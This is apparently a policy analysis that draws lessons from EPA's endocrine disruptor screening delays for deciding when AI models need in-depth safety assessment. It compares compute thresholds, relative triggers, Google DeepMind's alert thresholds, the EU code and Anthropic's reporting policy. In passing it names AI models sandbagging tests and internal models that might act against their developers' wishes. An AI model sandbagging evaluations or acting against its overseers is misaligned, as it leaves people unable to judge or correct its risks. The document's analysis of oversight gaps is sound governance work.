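The other seven tests have no validated substitute, so EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Chemical Screening and Testing Progress* calls the results for the 1,800 chemicals partial. The models cannot show whether a chemical changes how much hormone the body makes, and they do not cover the thyroid. The thyroid gap is serious because all 18 of the chemicals that EPA flagged in 2015 had shown possible interaction with the thyroid system, and four of the five human health studies that its scientists wanted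 were thyroid studies. One of those four was for DCPA, a weedkiller that EPA later suspended.

Vertebrates have about 50 known hormones, but even the full Tier 1 set was designed around only three hormone systems, so a chemical that disrupts insulin, for instance, could pass every test.

### The 2023 plan and progress since

In December 2022 farm worker and environmental groups sued EPA again (Alianza Nacional de Campesinas, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2022). The suit led to a settlement two years later. In the meantime, EPA published a plan to rebuild the programme.

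The plan starts with human effects and with conventional pesticides, a group that excludes germ-killers and biological products. It also makes more use of studies that EPA already has. Since shortly after 1998, companies registering a new conventional pesticide have had to submit an updated two-generation rat study, the same study that Tier 2 would require for oestrogen and androgen effects in people. Where EPA has that study or a newer equivalent, it now considers Tier 1 tests for those hormones unnecessary. EPA sorted 403 cases, most covering a single active ingredient, by the evidence it had in August 2023.

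| Evidence on oestrogen and androgen effects | Cases | What EPA planned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable rat study | 86 | Decide without more data on these hormones |
| No suitable rat study; a model shows activity | 30 | Demand data first (Group 1) |
| No suitable rat study; no model results | 126 | Look for existing data, then decide (Group 2) |
| No suitable rat study; models show no activity | 161 | Examine later (Group 3) |

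The cheap models have a more limited role here than Tier 1 had in the original design. They flagged 30 of the 191 cases for which EPA had results (16%), and EPA puts those at the front of the queue. It puts the other 161 at the back but does not treat them as cleared. This is a sensible way to use a partial screen, provided that EPA eventually gets to those 161 cases.

The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on EDSP Near Term Strategies for Implementation* (2024) criticised the plan for scaling back the original programme. It said that the plan left out inert ingredients and contaminants in drinking water, would not routinely consider wildlife, and paid less attention to the thyroid until faster thyroid tests became available. On wildlife, EPA replied that the science is less developed for most animals than for people, and that the agency is already reducing wildlife's exposure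 to pesticides in other ways. Lower exposure helps, but it does not show which pesticides disrupt hormones.

EPA had planned to demand data on the 30 priority cases in spring 2024. It sent the demands for 24 chemicals between 30 September and 25 November, according to EPA (2025). Mondaq's *EPA Resumes Testing Under the Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program* describes this as only the programme's second round of test demands, after one that began in 2009. Manufacturers can run the tests, point to existing data or ask for a waiver.

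The settlement became final on 12 December 2024. *Victory! EPA Ends Decades of Inaction on Assessing Endocrine-Disrupting Harms of Pesticides* (2024), by the Center for Food Safety, one of the groups that sued, says that EPA will collect data over five years and complete assessments for 86 pesticides over ten. These appear to be the 86 pesticides in the table for which EPA already had a suitable rat study. If so, EPA has given itself ten years to assess the pesticides with the most complete evidence. Beyond Pesticides (2024), another campaign group, objected that the process was too slow and too narrow.

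EPA has made little progress on the remaining pesticides. Its *Status of Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Priority Group 2 and 3 Chemicals* shows that by 31 March 2026 it had issued one data demand in these two groups, for the fungicide tolclofos-methyl. It had marked three other pesticides as having enough data, exempted two and moved one out of the programme. The other entries, well over 200, had no status. EPA intends to deal with each when it comes up for its regular review, which the law requires every 15 years.

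The rat studies may not always be available. The National Law Review's *EPA Updates New Approach Methods to Replace Animal Testing for Chemical Assessments* (2026) reports that EPA has recommitted to ending tests on mammals by 2035. EPA would then need other ways to get the information it now gets from the two-generation study, and it has no validated replacement for most of Tier 1, let alone Tier 2.

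### How much of the delay came from tiering

EPA's own records, including EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Timeline* (2024), make it possible to separate some of the causes.

| Period | Length | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| August 1996 to August 1998 | 2 years | Designing the programme |
| August 1998 to October 2009 | 11 years | Validating Tier 1 tests and choosing chemicals |
| October 2009 to June 2015 | Nearly 6 years | Running and judging Tier 1 tests |
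| June 2015 to July 2021 | 6 years | Little testing; reconsidering the flags |

Tiering explains only part of the longest delay. The law required validated tests, so a single-tier programme would also have had to validate its tests. But two tiers meant two sets of tests, and EPA finished the second set late. It published final guidelines for the fish, amphibian and quail studies in August 2015, two months after it had said which chemicals needed fish and amphibian studies.

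A first tier has to handle cases much faster than they arrive. EPA's expensive first tier could not, and better management would not have solved this design problem. Even if EPA had obeyed Congress and ordered tests for 25 more chemicals a year, all of them pesticides, screening the 1,263 untested pesticides would have taken about 50 years. If about 20 new pesticides had also joined the queue each year, the backlog would have shrunk by only five a year and taken about 250 years to clear.

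Neither the law nor the design set a deadline for moving a flagged chemical into Tier 2. Tiered programmes are prone to this weakness because managers can stop between tiers without formally cancelling anything. EPA's managers never had to announce that they would not study the 18 chemicals, because they could keep reviewing whether to do so.

The programme's problems after 2015 came mostly from leadership and money. By then EPA had validated tests, published criteria and a list of chemicals, so nothing in the design prevented it from issuing orders. Staff told the Inspector General that previous leaders had not made the decisions. EPA has since blamed a lack of support from its leaders at the time and repeated presidential proposals to eliminate the programme's budget. But the staff shortage was partly EPA's own choice, because it employed fewer people than its budget allowed.

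The programme would probably have moved even more slowly without outside pressure, and there is little sign that lawsuits delayed it. The first lawsuit led to a timetable, although EPA missed it. The 2023 plan came ten months after the second, and EPA says it was partly a response to the complaint.

### Lessons for testing AI models

The clearest lesson is that missing data should have a consequence. EPA will not process an application to sell a new conventional pesticide unless the company submits a rat study or an equivalent. To get the same kind of study for a pesticide already on the market, EPA has to demand it, and the manufacturer can keep selling while EPA waits. Delay therefore costs the company money only when the pesticide is new. AI developers and regulators also have to decide whether an in-depth study should come before or after a model's release. A study that comes after release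 needs a deadline and a restriction that takes effect if the study is late.

EPA's experience also supports preparing in-depth studies before the screen flags anything, which a standing team for AI trials could do. The agency published its final guidelines for the wildlife studies only after it had said which chemicals needed them.

OpenAI sets indicative thresholds in advance, which addresses the problem the Inspector General found when EPA changed its criteria. A developer will sometimes have good reason to change a threshold after seeing results, because a test turns out to be faulty. It should then apply the new threshold to the models that passed as well as those it flagged, and let outsiders see both sets of results.

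EPA's use of ToxCast suggests that when a screen covers only part of a hazard, a good result can lower a case's priority without closing the case. A developer might likewise treat a low score on biology questions as a reason to study other models first rather than as proof that the model is safe. This approach fails if new cases keep arriving and assessors never reach the low-priority ones, which could easily happen with models that developers replace every few months.

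Other parts of EPA's experience do not apply to AI. Developers cannot spend nine years validating an AI test, because the models it was built for would be out of use by then. They can update an automated test in weeks, whereas EPA had to wait for rats to grow up and breed. A first tier costing $500,000 per case is impractical for 10,000 chemicals, but testing 20 leading AI models a year would cost $10 million, which the companies that build them could easily afford.

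## What should trigger an in-depth AI assessment

EPA's flagged chemicals waited years for further study, partly because no rule set a date for it. AI developers and regulators have to choose which events start an in-depth study and who may skip one. The break-even formula gives how probable a hazard must be before a study is worth its cost. But nobody can observe that probability directly, so an escalation rule has to rely on something observable. Six triggers are in use: the amount of computation used in training, the gain over the last fully tested model, a test score, the time since the last study, a change in how people can use the model, and an official's judgement.

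### Training compute

The EU's AI Act associates systemic risk with the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as additions and multiplications. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risk.

Developers can estimate the total before they train anything. For most language models it is roughly

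training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's line. The estimate costs almost nothing, and a model cannot lower it by refusing questions or sandbagging.

But the figure measures the resources used to build a model, not its abilities. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above the threshold. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) says the threshold still captured every frontier model in July 2025. As training budgets grow, however, it will also capture many models that are far from the frontier.

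The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a code of practice for companies covered by the Act. When it came out, the independent experts who led its drafting warned that they had written the rules for about 5 to 15 companies, but that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, according to estimates they cited. If 300 models each needed a study as long as METR's study of Anthropic, the work would occupy about 180 full-time evaluators. The drafters suggested raising the threshold, giving companies a quick way to contest the presumption, or adding measures of ability.

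Raising the training compute threshold would reduce the workload, but it would also let more of the dangerous models skip in-depth assessment, because developers can make models more capable in several ways without much extra training compute.

In distillation, a small model learns from a large model's answers. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters writes a trillion tokens of text. At about two operations per parameter per token, that takes 2 × 10^24 operations. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on the text takes another 1.2 × 10^23. Even if a regulator counts both, the total is about a fifth of the EU's threshold, although the small model may have learned much of the large one's skill in a particular field.

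Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between training compute and capability, because it concentrates training on tasks that software can score, such as programming. Two models with the same total compute can therefore differ greatly in what they can do. OpenAI noted in its 2025 framework that new reasoning techniques also improve models with less additional training.

Longer reasoning uses computation after training, so it does not count towards total training compute. In AISI's 2026 cybersecurity tests, larger token budgets let the leading models complete much longer tasks with no extra training.

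A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable way to decide which companies must run tests, since regulators can apply it early and cheaply. But falling below the threshold is weak evidence that a model is safe enough to leave untested, especially for biological design tools, some of which need little computing power.

### Small gains between full studies

A relative trigger compares a new model with the last one that had an in-depth assessment, so the threshold rises as models improve. Until February 2026, Anthropic used a fourfold increase in effective compute. In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

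A developer can stay below such a trigger for a long time. Suppose it fully assesses one model in January and then releases four more during the year, with 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.9 times the first model's effective compute, so that none reaches the fourfold trigger. If better fine-tuning and tools add the equivalent of another threefold increase in compute over the year, as Anthropic once estimated, the last model's total gain over the first is equivalent to nearly 12 times the compute. The fourfold trigger alone would not require a full assessment of any of the four models, but Anthropic's six-month condition would require one around July.

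The six-month condition also had a weakness. Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether either condition applied, but the critic who had disputed its claims about elicitation objected that "routinely" set no deadline. A company that first checked after eight months could still say that it checked routinely. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy did call for a full assessment at least every six months. Another commenter thought that the six months determined when an assessment should start, not when it should finish. If so, and if the work took a month, results could arrive seven months after the previous round. The participants agreed about what Anthropic intended, but outsiders need a date to tell whether a company has kept its promise.

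A relative trigger also carries forward any mistake in the last full study. If weak elicitation made the reference model look harmless, a new model that is only slightly more capable will look harmless too.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind later dropped its fixed intervals. The second version of its framework said only that the company intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly". The main requirement in the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), is that Google carry out what it calls a critical capability assessment before it first deploys a new frontier model outside the company.

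The framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm unless Google adds protections. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that may appear earlier. Google tests how close a model is to each level with "early warning evaluations", using suitable tools and extra computing time.

For each critical level, Google also sets an alert threshold, which can combine test results with expert opinion. The alert is meant to come early enough that a model will not reach the critical level before its next full assessment. For example, if a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60 and models typically gain 15 points between assessments, the alert threshold should be no higher than 45, and lower if the test underestimates ability. Google says it may lower the threshold or test more often if progress speeds up.

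When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google examines how close the model is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and prepares a response. The response can include changing the threshold if Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. Allowing such changes makes sense when the test has proved too easy, but it also lets a developer move a threshold because a model has crossed it, which is the kind of change EPA's Inspector General criticised.

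Google requires another full assessment of a later version of a released model only if the version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To check, staff look at the model's size, origins and general benchmark results after each round of post-training, and may run shortened early warning tests. A version that has improved only in virology might show little change on the general benchmarks and so never get the shortened tests.

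Google can also skip the full assessment for a low-risk deployment, such as one to a small group of trusted testers. Its governance staff must first decide that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a critical level. This exemption is more cautious than one based on a low score because it does not depend on the screening result being correct.

### When the EU code requires a full assessment

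The EU code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to comply with the AI Act. It requires tiered testing throughout each model's life. Between full assessments, companies run what the code calls lighter-touch evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points they choose themselves. The trigger points can be based on time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access, the computing budget for each answer or the tools available to the model. Companies have to describe and justify their choices in a document that goes to the EU's AI Office.

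A full assessment has four steps. The company identifies the risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and, if not, adds protections and starts again. It can reuse earlier work that still applies. The European Commission's text requires this process in three situations:

- before the company puts a model on the EU market
- when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example because of further training, new tools, a serious incident or a better testing method
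- at least every six months for its most capable models on the market

The code therefore comes close to the third view for new models, since even a model with low screening scores needs a full assessment before release. That assessment must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and leave a safety margin for weak elicitation and for abilities the model might gain later. The code lists uplift trials as a possible method but does not require them, so a full assessment can still cost much less than the virus trial.

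If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for reassessment, it must finish the reassessment before it releases the change. For other events, such as an incident, it has "a reasonable amount of time". The company must normally give the AI Office its report by the release date. It may send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith and the company provides an interim report without delay. So officials may first see the complete evidence three weeks after the public gets the model.

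The six-month requirement has three exceptions. A company does not have to update its report if the model's abilities, behaviour and tools have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The second exception weakens the requirement only slightly, because the more capable model will need its own assessment before release.

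The exception for similar models could let more risks go undetected. According to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company relies partly on comparable benchmark performance to show that a model is similar to one that already complies with the code. If it succeeds, it also doesn't need outside evaluators to test the model before release. For the six-month exception, the company must show similarity for each risk it has identified, and its report must explain how the model meets the criteria.

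This is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, much like testing only the strongest model in a family. But it means benchmark results determine which models outsiders examine. Once models score near the maximum on those benchmarks, the company could conclude in good faith that a much stronger model is similar to an older one.

### Anthropic's reporting calendar and internal models

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced the fourfold trigger with regular risk reports. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still current in mid-November, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. It covers every publicly released model and any internal model that Anthropic considers significantly riskier than those in an earlier report because it might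 act against its developers' wishes or automate research.

A model released the day after a coverage date could wait about seven months for its first risk report, though it would normally have a system card. Anthropic therefore also analyses individual models separately in two situations. It publishes an analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For an internal model that poses significantly greater risks of the two kinds above, it has 30 days to publish one.

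The 30 days begin when Anthropic determines that the model poses those risks, not when staff start using it. A company that takes three months to make that determination can publish four months after staff start using the model and still meet the deadline. The policy also requires Anthropic to report its test results for every covered model, but doesn't specify the tests.

Any trigger based on release misses internal use, an important gap that the Hugging Face breach showed. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report disclosed two successors to Claude Mythos 5. Staff were already using the more capable one heavily for tasks such as writing software. A rule requiring assessment only at product launch would not have covered that model.

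In late November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would trigger assessment earlier. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, developers would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if they found the risk unacceptable. An assessment before training can check whether the developer is ready for a plausible worst case, although it cannot measure the model's eventual capabilities.

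### A threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it can be to detect a trigger in time. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. If a normal year brings the equivalent of a ninefold increase in compute, making two years' progress in one would bring an 81-fold increase.

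*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

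Acting on a forecast avoids waiting for benchmark results, which appear only after the faster research has happened. But outsiders cannot check the decision without seeing the forecast. Anthropic did not identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expected, and METR could not publish forecasts it had seen.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a risk report covers a model that crosses this threshold and the report's redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions. But the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the announcement, said this model probably had not crossed it. It is unclear whether the requirement applies if the company as a whole has met the threshold but no single model has. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can ask for an outside review in any case.

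### Who decides, and by when

Under OpenAI's framework, a score above an indicative threshold permits a Deep Dive but does not require one. OpenAI chooses the tests, sets the thresholds and decides whether to investigate a score that exceeds them.

Anthropic has given the clearest reasons for leaving such decisions to judgement. In 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance, it argued that such tests might miss new risks or trigger alarms too early. Its best tests also changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. Discretion lets officials respond to warning signs that the rules don't cover, and be stricter than the rules require. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, although Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

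Deadlines can also make studies worse. Under its original three-month interval, Anthropic finished one round three days late and said the extra time had improved its elicitation.

The case for automatic triggers is that people face pressure when a flag arrives. A release may be days away, competitors may be ahead, and the officials who would order a study are often also responsible for the launch. Words such as "significant" and "material" let them conclude that no study is needed. This discretion matters most in close cases, such as Anthropic's August report. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the unredacted figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking it had not.

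A deadline also makes it possible to tell when a test is overdue, which a requirement for "routine" checks does not. Anthropic could report that it was three days late only because its policy set a fixed interval between tests.

Most arguments for discretion are about how to test a model, not whether to test it. A rule can set the event that triggers an assessment, the question to investigate and the deadline, and leave the method to experts. Anthropic's trouble with the three-month interval is a reason to allow more time, perhaps more than six months for some studies, but not to remove the limit.

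Ordering an in-depth study should probably be easier than cancelling or postponing one. Officials should be free to order a study that no rule requires, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. To cancel or postpone a required study, they should need a written reason and the approval of someone who is not responsible for the release. The EU code already includes part of this, since it presumes that a large company will have an executive who is in charge of monitoring risk and does not also run research or products. If the deadline passes without a result, restrictions should apply automatically, so that companies have a reason not to delay.

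Developers would still have some control over whether a trigger fires. Combining triggers helps, because a model that stays under a compute limit may still reach a test score or date that triggers an assessment. Combining them also leads to more assessments of harmless models, so the triggers that are easy to check should come with a quick way to show that an earlier assessment still applies.

| Trigger | When the signal arrives | Cost of checking | Typical false negative | How a developer could game it |
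|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Almost nothing | A small distilled model, or one that reasons for longer | Stay just under the limit, or distil a larger model |
| Gain over the last fully tested model | Partly before training, partly after early tests | Low | Several small gains, or a jump in one narrow skill | Choose benchmarks that show little improvement |
| Absolute test score | Once there is a version to test | Low to moderate, depending on elicitation | A capable model with a poor harness or a small budget | Test weakly, or raise the threshold afterwards |
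| Elapsed time | On a fixed date | Nothing to check, but some studies will be unnecessary | A sudden advance soon after the last study | Release just after a study, or rush the next one |
| Change in deployment | Just before a release or new use; after the event for incidents | Low for releases, higher for continuous monitoring | A dangerous model that only staff use | Keep the model internal, or call a wide release a trial |
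| Official's discretion | At any time | Staff time | A warning that officials explain away | Delay the decision that starts the clock |
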